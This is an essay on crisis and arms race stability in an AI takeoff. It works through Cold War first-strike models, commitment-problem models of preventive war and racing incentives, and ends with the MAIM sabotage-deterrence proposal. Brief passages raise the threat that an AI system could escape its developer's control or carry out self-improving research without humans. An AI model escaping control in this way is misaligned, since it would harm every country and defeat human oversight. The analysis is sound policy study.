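# Crisis Stability and Arms Race Stability in an AI Takeoff

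## What crisis stability and arms race stability meant in the Cold War

Crisis stability and arms race stability are ideas from Cold War nuclear strategy. A confrontation has crisis stability when neither side would gain by attacking first, and neither fears the other's attack enough to strike first itself. A rivalry has arms race stability when neither side can gain a lasting advantage by building up its arsenal, so neither feels pressed to do so. American strategists developed these ideas around 1960 with bombers and missiles in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed them because a state that built far more capable AI than its rivals might upset the balance of power, and rivals who expect this may race to build it first or attack to stop it.

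By the late 1950s, each superpower had reason to fear that the other could destroy much of its nuclear force on the ground by firing first. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin warned that the United States and the Soviet Union might end up in a war neither wanted because they were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes this line in a critical look at Schelling's legacy. Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" to mean cooperation between potential enemies over their forces to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. They saw disarmament as one way of doing this, though sometimes a bad one.

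In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side came to fear the other's fear, even if both calculated rationally. A government that does not want war may strike because it thinks its rival is about to, while the rival is preparing only because it fears that strike. The political scientist Robert Jervis compared this predicament to that of a policeman in a dark alley, facing a suspect who seems to hold a weapon.

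### Two questions about attack and defence

The term "strategic stability" covers both ideas, but it has never had one meaning. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START arms talks, found people using it in three senses. The broadest means little more than peaceful relations. The narrowest means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first and no incentive to build up their nuclear forces. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still starts from those two conditions.

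Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, would narrow the definition further, so that only fear of the other side's first strike counts. This would exclude the case of a weak state that is losing a conventional war and might use a nuclear weapon to frighten its enemy into stopping. Acton separates the two cases because they need different remedies. Better-protected missiles would not prevent the weak state from firing, but a stronger conventional army might.

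*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) offers the clearest way to tell the two kinds of stability apart. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. For Jervis, its severity depends on two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of the rival's attacking forces, and the answer mostly governs arms races. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack. The answer to that question governs behaviour in a crisis.

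The price of defence affects whether spending in an arms race levels off. If a rival spends 100 on attacking forces, a state offsets this with 50 on defence, the rival answers with 25, and the responses keep halving, total spending levels off near 200. If every response has to be a fifth larger than the move that provoked it, spending keeps growing.

States can find it hard to stay out of an arms race even when it would leave neither side better off. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility of neither side building.

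The two questions can have different answers for the same weapon. Britain and Germany ran an intense naval race before 1914, but when war came, neither fleet had much reason to rush to attack the other, because mines, submarines and coastal guns made an attack on a defended harbour hopeless. On land, by contrast, each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain a permanent advantage.

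*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* objects to this story. It argues that most historians now explain the First World War by deliberate political choices, with mobilization schedules in a lesser role, and that there is little evidence of modern wars starting mainly through accident or the momentum of an arms race. Acton replies that advocates of stability never said weapons alone cause wars. They claim that once relations have broken down for some other reason, no government should feel rushed into firing. That seems a fair defence, though it makes the concept narrower than much Cold War writing suggested.

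### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A state attacks pre-emptively because it thinks the other side is about to attack. It attacks preventively because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later, whether or not an attack is imminent. The terms are easy to confuse, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay on AI in nuclear forces, uses both for the same pressure in one paragraph.

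Both pre-emptive and preventive motives were present in 1914. The fear of losing the race to mobilize was pre-emptive. German generals also worried that Russia's army would be too strong to beat once it finished expanding, around 1917. This motive was preventive, because it would have existed even without a crisis that summer. Bismarck had called preventive war suicide from fear of death. But as Jervis points out, he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose when it began. A leader can move from one view to the other without noticing.

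Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, according to Acton, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to do the same. Early American plans also relied heavily on pre-emption.

Measures that reduce the motive for a pre-emptive attack may do nothing to prevent a preventive one. States pre-empt because their forces are vulnerable and they feel pressure to act quickly, so forces that can survive an attack remove most of the motive, and good communication between capitals helps with the rest. But a state whose missiles are safe this year may still attack if it expects a rival to be able to find them in five years. The rival's assurances may not help, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength (the commitment problem). An arms race that one side expects to lose can therefore end in an attack, even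 if neither side's forces are vulnerable at the time.

### A worked example with missiles

Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has a 0.8 chance of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must fire all 100 to target every silo. If each missile carries ten warheads that can fly to separate targets, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 20 missiles. Each silo then has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving.

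| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles on each side before the attack | 100 | 100 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Silos destroyed, on average | 80 | 96 |
| Attacker's remaining missiles | 0 | 80 (800 warheads) |
| Victim's remaining missiles | 20 | 4 (40 warheads) |

The forces are equal in both worlds, and a treaty that counted missiles would treat them alike, but only the ten-warhead world gives an advantage to the side that strikes first. In the single-warhead world, the attacker falls behind whatever the size of its attack, because it destroys only four-fifths as many missiles as it fires. The attacker comes out ahead once each missile carries two warheads, because two warheads aimed at separate silos destroy an average of 1.6 missiles for each missile fired.

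Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) turned this sort of reasoning into a general test in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, written at RAND, the research organization that did much of the US Air Force's strategic analysis. They held that two superpowers have first-strike stability when each believes that a crisis would give the other no reason to strike first. They measured it by comparing what a state would lose by striking first with what it might lose by waiting and being struck.

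In a simplified model, let F be the damage a state expects to suffer if it strikes first, S the damage if it strikes second, and p the chance that its rival will attack if it waits. A state that strikes first suffers F for certain, while one that waits suffers p × S on average. Striking first therefore looks better when p is greater than F/S.

Suppose damage is proportional to the number of warheads the enemy has left to use against cities. In the ten-warhead world, a state that goes first faces 40 warheads and a state that goes second faces 800. F/S is 0.05, so a 5 percent chance of attack is enough to make striking first look sensible. A leader who puts the chance at 3 percent may well raise that estimate on realizing that the rival is making the same calculation, which is Schelling's multiplier. In the single-warhead world, the attacker has no warheads left for cities, so S is zero and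 no level of suspicion justifies going first.

Much depends here on the assumption about damage. Forty warheads would ruin any country, and if 40 is nearly as bad as 800, F/S is close to one and only a state almost certain of attack has reason to strike first. This is why strategists prized second-strike capability, the ability to survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. The superpowers had submarines and bombers as well as silos, and Kent and colleagues found no undue first-strike instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988.

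Such models cover only part of what happens in a crisis. Acton treats first-strike stability as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because emotion, bad advice and misperception also matter and nobody has a formula for them. He also thinks a frightened state is much more likely to use a few weapons as a warning than to launch the massive disarming strike that the models describe.

### Second-strike capability and the arms race

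Forces that can survive an attack should also slow the arms race. Jervis gave the example of missile submarines. Their missiles in the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and navies used other equipment to hunt submarines. Each side could build as many missile submarines as it liked without threatening the other's, so a build-up by one side gave the other no military reason to respond.

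Acton goes further and calls crisis instability and arms race instability the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. China's defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969 because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. Nikita Khrushchev was content with a modest long-range force until early 1962. He then learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's crisis over Berlin. This discovery seems to have helped push him to send missiles to Cuba and, later, to begin a major build-up at home.

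The Soviet Union kept building up its nuclear forces through the 1970s, well after it had a force that could survive a first strike. The analyst David Yost took this as evidence against the idea of arms race stability. Acton replies that a secure second strike was necessary for the buildup to stop but not sufficient, since states arm for many reasons. He argues that a fairer test is whether states start building when they fear for their forces, as the Soviet Union did. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves arms race stability as a decent account of why some races start and a poor guide to when they end.

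### Where the two kinds conflict

A measure that eases one danger often fails to ease the other, even when the same fear lies behind both. Limits on weapon numbers are the simplest example. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), Schelling warned that thinking about surprise attack could produce "a downright reversal" of the usual disarmament answer. In the single-warhead world, if a state needs 20 surviving missiles to deter an attack, it has enough when each side starts with 100. If a treaty cuts both sides to 25, a full attack leaves it with only five. The treaty has slowed the arms race but made the next crisis more dangerous. Kent and colleagues came to a similar view of the real arsenals, concluding that reductions would do little for stability, and might reduce it, unless the missiles were also based in better ways.

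Less intuitively, missile defence can also encourage a first strike, because it works better against a weakened retaliation than against a full attack. In the ten-warhead world, a shield that can stop 40 warheads barely helps a state that waits and faces 800 or more, but it can stop the entire retaliation if that state strikes first and leaves its victim with only 40. For this reason, official American reports regularly described the country's own vulnerability to Soviet missiles as stabilizing (Payne 2021). Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that a nationwide defence on either side would generally erode first-strike stability, though a thin one against accidental launches or small attacks by third countries might not.

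Defences also looked bad for arms race stability. In the 1960s Glenn Kent, then an Air Force general, studied every available means of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack. *Thinking About America's Defense*, his memoir, relates that the study concluded the Soviets could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, at less cost.

Both arguments supported the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences and kept only small local ones. Freedman, in *Strategic Arms Control*, reports that the treaty came to be seen as the most important achievement of modern arms control because it addressed the original concern about crisis stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, however, suggests that Washington might have done better without the treaty, letting Moscow waste money on a defensive system that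 few American experts thought would work.

Crisis stability and arms race stability conflict over how a state overcomes missile defences. The cheap way is to put more warheads on each missile. This helps arms race stability, because a state that can overwhelm any defence need not panic when its rival starts building one, or dig hundreds of new silos in reply. But if the warheads are accurate and can fly to separate targets, the same missiles produce the lopsided result in the table. Jervis notes that some arms controllers therefore favoured multiple warheads that could not be aimed separately, which could get through a city's defences but were of little use against silos.

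The 1972 agreements limited the number of weapons but not their quality. They did nothing to stop the deployment of MIRVs, which the United States had begun two years earlier. Both sides kept to the numerical limits, but *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* judges that they entered a costlier and arguably more destabilizing race in accuracy, stealth and speed.

The same essay gives the Soviet SS-20 as an example of the opposite. This medium-range missile, aimed at Western Europe, was mobile and hard to destroy, as American negotiators had said a stabilizing weapon should be. But its deployment set off the Euromissile crisis, and NATO fielded new missiles of its own.

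By the end of the Cold War, the two governments had largely accepted the strategists' reasoning. At their Washington summit in June 1990, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement on strategic stability. They agreed that future talks should seek further reductions that were stabilizing, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, reduce the concentration of warheads on missiles and bombers, give priority to forces likely to survive an attack, and find an appropriate relationship between offence and defence.

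The START II treaty of 1993 was meant to do this by banning land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It would have moved both countries towards the single-warhead column of the table. Russian critics objected that their country relied on such missiles more than the United States did, and would have to build hundreds of new single-warhead ones to keep up. Russia's parliament ratified the treaty in 2000 on the understanding that the ABM Treaty would remain in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, and the ban never took effect. The United States later reduced its own silo-based missiles to one warhead each, but Russia kept its multiple-warhead missiles, which were also its cheapest way to counter American missile defenses.

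### Four terms for the AI case

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls the concept a moving target because people once thought a computer that won at chess would be smart, but after one won, they called it programming. Two governments could disagree about whether the same system qualifies as AGI, a problem that people counting missiles did not have.

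Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Strategists care about it because it might give its owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. One way to gain that advantage would be to find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles reliably enough to destroy them in a single strike. This would eliminate the second-strike capability on which Cold War stability rested.

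Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Writers describe it by its speed (perhaps weeks, perhaps decades), its smoothness (whether progress is steady or comes in jumps), and the gap between competitors while it lasts. A slow takeoff with one state far ahead is very different from a fast one with two states level.

Visibility is how accurately and how soon one state can observe another's AI progress. In 1972, the superpowers could count each other's missile silos from space, and their treaties depended on it. An AI model is a file on a computer, so satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the model can do. Proposals for keeping the peace differ in how much visibility they need. MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a standoff in which each state threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, needs a lot of it.

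## How each kind of instability arises in an AI race

To apply these ideas to AI, we have to decide what counts as a strike and what counts as a build-up. A strike could take two forms, usually from opposite sides. A state that is falling behind might attack its rival's AI projects through sabotage, cyberattack or the bombing of data centres. A state that is ahead might disarm its rival with weapons its AI helped design. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports worries that AI might also help such a state build a defence that could stop every missile fired in return.

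The build-up consists of advanced chips, the data centres that hold them, and the research that turns computing power into more capable models. AI increasingly does some of this research itself, so a better model, unlike a bigger stock of missiles, can help build its successor. A small early lead could therefore grow into a large one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give this as one reason the United States might acquire powerful AI well before other countries.

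### Where the comparison with missiles fails

Destroying a rival's data centre leaves its nuclear forces intact and gives it a reason to use them, whereas destroying a missile silo removes warheads that might have hit the attacker's own cities. So in the first-strike model, F, the damage from going first, is no smaller than S, the damage from going second. Even a government certain that an attack was coming would not protect itself by bombing data centres. The motive for attacking an AI project is therefore preventive. A pre-emptive motive would appear only if AI produced weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, because the side that fired first might then escape retaliation.

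The strike might not even stop the project. Engineers can rebuild a data centre, and someone may have stored a copy of the model elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would stop the project.

AI is also a civilian technology. Companies would build data centres to serve their customers even if their country had no rival, so growth in computing power is not in itself evidence of an arms race. Such growth is also a poor reason for war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity", though they think either might take the risk if the other seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. Private ownership may not reassure a rival much. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers responded to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind,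 by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Some measures are hard to assign to just one kind of instability. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories. The American team was trying to slow a rival's build-up without using force, but the export ban could have looked much like a strike to the Chinese side.

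Finally, AI may endanger the state that builds it. Nuclear arsenals had accidents, but no superpower thought a better missile might escape its control. Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility that an AI system could, and the harm could reach every country, whoever built it. Any account of why states race has to include this shared risk.

### Why a promise not to use the lead may fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle some bargain should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why governments that understand this still fight. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise to restrain itself later.

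Owen Cotton-Barratt was early in applying this argument to AI, in the June 2024 forum post *AI takeoff and nuclear war*: "If you're about to build a superweapon, I might want to attack now." Both sides might prefer a deal in which the builder promised not to use the weapon, but the other side has little reason to trust the promise. States keep many of their promises because they will meet again and can punish one another, but a state that got far enough ahead during a takeoff might be impossible to punish. Cotton-Barratt adds that the danger could arise before the weapon exists.

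The post distinguishes two ways peace could break down. In "fundamental instability", no peaceful arrangement exists that every side has an interest in keeping. In "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists, but leaders miss it because events move too fast, they misread their position, or they hold out for better terms. Cotton-Barratt thinks the risk of failure to navigate is probably easier to reduce. The conditions below cover only fundamental instability, so they leave out much of what could go wrong.

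In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Delaney similarly argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a rival's success with superintelligence would be far better than a nuclear war if the rival could somehow guarantee that it would share the gains and leave other countries alone. Delaney calls the war that might follow without such a guarantee pre-emptive, but it would be preventive.

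AI weakens the usual guarantees. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty that looks huge today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. A government's intentions could also change once total dominance came within reach, so even a sincere promise might not last. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that no realistic commitment can change a state's calculation when its survival is at stake.

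### When a state that is falling behind attacks

Fearon turned the commitment problem into an exact condition for preventive attack, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, made it more general. Suppose two states share a stake, such as influence over trade and territory, that pays 1 in every period. Each values a payment one period away at 0.9 of a payment now, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war takes the stake for good, and fighting costs the laggard 0.5. If its chance of winning is p, the value of fighting is

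M = p/(1 − 0.9) − 0.5, or 10p − 0.5.

If the laggard waits, the rising state can at most hand over everything the stake pays this period, which is 1. In the next period the rising state will offer only just enough to keep the laggard from fighting, and that amount is M at the new odds. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × M next period, and the laggard attacks when

M now − 0.9 × M next period > 1.

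Suppose p is about to drop from 0.4 to 0.1 in one step. M is 3.5 now and will be 0.5 next period, so the left side is 3.5 − 0.45 = 3.05, and the laggard attacks. If p instead falls by 0.05 a period over six periods, M falls from 3.5 to 3.0 in the first period and the left side is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8. The left side then shrinks by 0.05 each period, reaching 0.55 in the last. The laggard loses the same amount of power in total but never attacks.

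The left side is also the amount the laggard must receive this period to keep the peace. The rising state can always give that much in the gradual decline, but in the sudden one it would have to give 3.05 from a stake worth 1 a period. The laggard still ends up with just 0.05 a period in the gradual decline, a twentieth of the stake, but fighting is never worth more to it than the next concession.

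The result matches Fearon's inequality, which uses the rising state's chances of winning now (p₁) and next period (p₂). The laggard attacks when 0.9p₂ − p₁ is greater than the cost of war times (1 − 0.9)². For the sudden shift, the difference is 0.81 − 0.60 = 0.21, well above the threshold of 0.005, so the laggard attacks. For the first gradual step, it is 0.585 − 0.60 = −0.015, so the laggard doesn't attack.

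In Powell's version, the rising state can credibly promise the laggard more, up to everything beyond what the rising state could secure for itself by fighting. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.5, it could secure 8.5 by fighting after the sudden shift, which leaves 1.5 for the laggard. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 to the laggard, which still attacks because fighting now is worth 3.5.

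The formula needs a correction when war is very costly. If M next period is negative, the laggard would rather accept nothing than fight, so the value of its future should be set to zero. With that correction, even the drop from 0.4 to 0.1 leads to an attack only if war costs the laggard less than 3, or 30 percent of the stake's value. Few governments would put the cost of a nuclear war that low. But a government that thought it might not survive could value the stake far more highly, and covert sabotage might cost it far less than open war.

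These results rest on strong assumptions: both governments know the odds and when they will change, neither fears losing more than it wants to win, they can divide the stake as finely as they like, and an attack settles the matter for good. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object to the last assumption because the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. This objection is especially relevant to AI, because if a raid on data centres delays the rival by a year, the attacker faces the same problem again a year later, and probably an angrier rival.

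History is another reason for caution. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare", so the case for worrying about AI depends on AI being an exception.

A government would also be unsure whether the shift was coming. Suppose the laggard thinks that p may drop from 0.4 to 0.1 next period but may also stay at 0.4. On these numbers, it attacks if it thinks the chance of the drop is above about 24 percent. Opinions about AI fall on both sides of that threshold. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a country that alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent. A laggard that expected its rival to develop superintelligence alone next period would attack if it shared Delaney's estimate and wait if it shared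 the reader's.

Powell shows that pre-emptive attack can arise in a similar way. A state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. If war costs each side 0.5, no peaceful division of the stake will hold when a state's chance of winning is more than 0.1 higher if it strikes first than if it strikes second. AI-made weapons that could disarm a nuclear power would surely give a larger advantage than that.

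Fearon doubts that this motive often causes wars by itself. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that the advantage of striking first made any settlement hopeless, and that they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He finds preventive motives more common, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also cites earlier work in which Powell concluded that Schelling's spiral of mutual fear would not arise between rational adversaries.

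### When a state speeds up

A state deciding whether to race faces a different calculation. It speeds up when

gain in its chance of leading × prize > cost + added shared risk.

The last term is the extra chance of catastrophe multiplied by what the state itself would lose. Suppose the prize for leading is worth 100, and speeding up would raise a state's chance of leading from 50 to 60 percent, an expected gain of 10. The extra effort reduces its payoff by 3. The haste also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which the state would lose 200, an expected loss of 4. The gain of 10 is more than the total loss of 7, so the state speeds up.

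Its rival has the same reason to speed up. When both have sped up, each is back at 50 percent, has spent 3, and faces 4 more percentage points of risk, equivalent to a loss of 8. Each is therefore 11 worse off than if neither had sped up. A state that now slowed down alone would save 7 and lose 10, so neither does. The British memorandum on railways near Persia described the same trap, but the railways carried no perceived risk of destroying both empires.

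In this example, a worse catastrophe discourages racing. If the state would lose 400 instead of 200, the right side rises to 11 and the state holds back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) finds that a worse catastrophe does not slow anyone down when a race is already under way. Tan's players decide when to deploy AI, and the loser ends up with roughly nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it, so the harm appears on both sides of the comparison between leading and following, and cancels out.

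Whether this holds depends on whether one state's restraint makes anyone safer. If the rival will deploy equally dangerous AI at the same moment anyway, holding back doesn't make a state safer. Racing then adds no shared risk, so only the cost of 3 counts against the gain of 10. If holding back does lower the danger, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In a RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's assumption seems too strong for most of a takeoff, when governments and companies are still choosing how fast to go, but it may be about right for the last days before a deployment.

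*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how strong the pull could be for three competing AI companies. In the model, each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A racing company would accept an extra month of delay only if it cut the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that served the companies' joint interest, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

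Most of that gap comes from the contest for the prize. A much smaller part comes from each company ignoring the harm its speed might do to the other two. In the model, racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule the takeoff takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would put half their computing power into research, which largely fixes the contest's share in advance. The exercise does show that impatience and disregard for others could not explain such a fast race on their own. States also differ from companies, since a government that feared domination might value the prize far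 more than any company does.

### Four kinds of takeoff

A lagging state's temptation to attack depends mainly on how far its position will fall in the next period. The temptation to race depends on how much a state can improve its chance of leading through extra effort, and on how valuable leading is.

The table's inputs are all illustrative. The costs of racing stay at 7. The gain from speeding up is based on a prize of 100, except in the slow and level case, where the prize is 60 because the follower soon catches up. Extra effort raises a state's chance of leading by 10 percentage points in that case, by 4 for a laggard with a clear gap to close, and by 20 when near-equal rivals approach a sudden jump.

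| Takeoff | Laggard's chance of winning a war | Attack test (attacks above 1) | Gain from speeding up (races above 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and level | 0.50 to 0.48 | 0.63 | 6 |
| Slow with a widening gap | 0.40 to 0.35 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Sudden with a clear leader | 0.40 to 0.10 | 3.05 | 4 |
| Sudden with near-equal rivals | 0.50 on average, then 0.50 to 0.10 once one pulls ahead | 0.45, then 4.05 | 20 |

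A slow and level takeoff is the most stable of the four cases, because neither state expects to lose much before the next round of bargaining and a short lead is worth little. However, the states only narrowly avoid a race, and raising the prize from 60 to 75 would be enough to start one. Even without a race, commercial demand would keep the data centres growing.

When the gap widens slowly, the laggard prefers each further concession to war. Its reason to race also fades. In Gan's formula for the contest, a month's head start raises a competitor's chance of winning by almost 2 percentage points if the two rivals are level, but making up a month adds only about 0.9 points for a competitor two years behind. The pressure to race would come early, while the states were still close and each knew that a small lead might compound.

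If takeoff is sudden and one state is clearly ahead, the laggard has more reason to attack than to race, because extra effort will not let it catch up in time but an attack might stop the leader from pulling away. Cotton-Barratt notes that if new weapons favoured the attacker, even a state well ahead might strike a rival to stop it from developing them.

The laggard also has to see the jump coming. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that China might be caught unawares if American AI took off too quickly, but that the United States might never gain a decisive advantage if it took off too slowly. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. On this account, the danger of preventive attack is greatest at intermediate speeds, where the shift is large enough to fear and slow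 enough to interrupt. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, however, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani warn that a very fast takeoff could open windows of vulnerability before states had time to adapt their forces.

The pressure to race is far stronger when near-equal rivals approach a sudden jump than in the other cases, because a little extra speed may decide which of them ends up ahead. Gan's model behaves similarly. At the model's starting level of sensitivity to arrival times, the companies use 50 percent of their computing power for research. Doubling that sensitivity raises the share to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and halving it lowers the share to 8 percent.

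At first, each state is as likely to rise as to fall, so its average prospects are no worse next period than now, which limits the temptation to attack. A government that feared defeat more than it valued victory might still be tempted. Once one side learns that it is behind, the result of the attack test rises from 0.45 to 4.05. Peace therefore depends on whether the losing side finds out in time to act.

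Near-equality need not lead to a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose capabilities can exceed what is safe. When the firms are tied, both pause if they are only a little past the safety threshold, but both race if they are further past it. They find that faster progress on safety, a higher risk of disaster and greater patience each favour a slower pace. Rivals who are level early in a takeoff may therefore behave differently from rivals who are level near its end.

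### How racing creates the shifts that tempt attack

A race can make a gradual shift in power sudden by shortening it. In the gradual decline, the laggard's chance of winning fell from 0.4 to 0.1 over six periods, and the laggard never attacked. If racing compresses the same fall into four equal steps, each step is 0.075, and the first attack test gives 3.5 − 0.9 × 2.75 = 1.025. The laggard now attacks, though the final balance of power is the same. Gan's companies compress their takeoff far more than this, from 69 months to 18.

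Progress also accelerates during the takeoff, because better AI speeds up the research. On the 18-month path in Gan's model, the first three months cover about 4 percent of the distance from start to finish, while the last three cover half of it. A rival three months behind therefore has little to worry about early on. By the end, the same delay amounts to a very large difference in capability, because the rival is only halfway there when the leader finishes.

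Slowing down does not automatically undo this. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* favours a lasting slowdown, but warns that a temporary pause could make the period afterwards more explosive or let some states keep working in secret. Cotton-Barratt still thinks a well-timed pause could help if governments used it to reach a shared view of their situation. Gan's model includes one reason for the warning, which is that chips keep accumulating while research is paused, so progress resumes with more computing power.

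The fear of attack can in turn speed up the race. A leader that expects sabotage has a reason to finish quickly, before its rival can organize a strike. But the faster the leader moves, the more power the laggard stands to lose next, and the stronger its reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is partly why a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. A government races because it believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage, but a rival that believes the same has reason to risk war to stop it from winning.

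## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that expects to lose an AI race has a reason to attack the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks can help keep the peace, because a government has less reason to bid for AI dominance if it knows its rivals will sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

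The paper predicts that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and advises governments to make the resulting standoff more stable. IAPS calls these two easily confused claims descriptive and normative MAIM. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the standoff is a disaster to avoid.

### Why a rival would not sit by

If only one state built superintelligence, it would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals will try to disable such a project before it succeeds.

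A credible promise to share the gains would not remove the fear of an accident. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that even the leader's allies would have good reason to worry.

They see the greatest danger in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to dominate, since China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one nobody could close.

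The argument also requires AI projects to be easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so big and hot that builders can't easily put them underground. They describe security at most AI companies as lax, and the supply chains for the best chips as fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. A state could fix some of these weaknesses, but the time and money required would slow it down in the race.

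The earlier example of a state deciding whether to speed up shows how the threat could restrain a build-up. Extra effort brought the state an expected gain of 10, cost it 3, and added shared risk worth 4. Suppose sabotage has a chance q of stopping the effort before either the gain or the risk arises. Speeding up then pays only if

(1 − q) × (10 − 4) > 3,

so the state holds back once q is above 0.5. In this example, the threat can work even if the saboteur fails almost half the time.

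### Keeping sabotage from turning into war

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several safeguards, most of them with Cold War precedents. One is a shared understanding of the escalation ladder, the order in which a state would move from milder to harsher measures. The ladder starts with spying and covert interference, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether a milder measure is enough.

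They also want large data centres built far from cities, as missile silos were, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They want governments to distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from data centres that merely serve customers. Governments could do this through inspections, some carried out by AI to protect commercial secrets. They believe a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand these inspections.

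The most unusual safeguard is to leave AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardened its project anyway and refused to talk, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to last only some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

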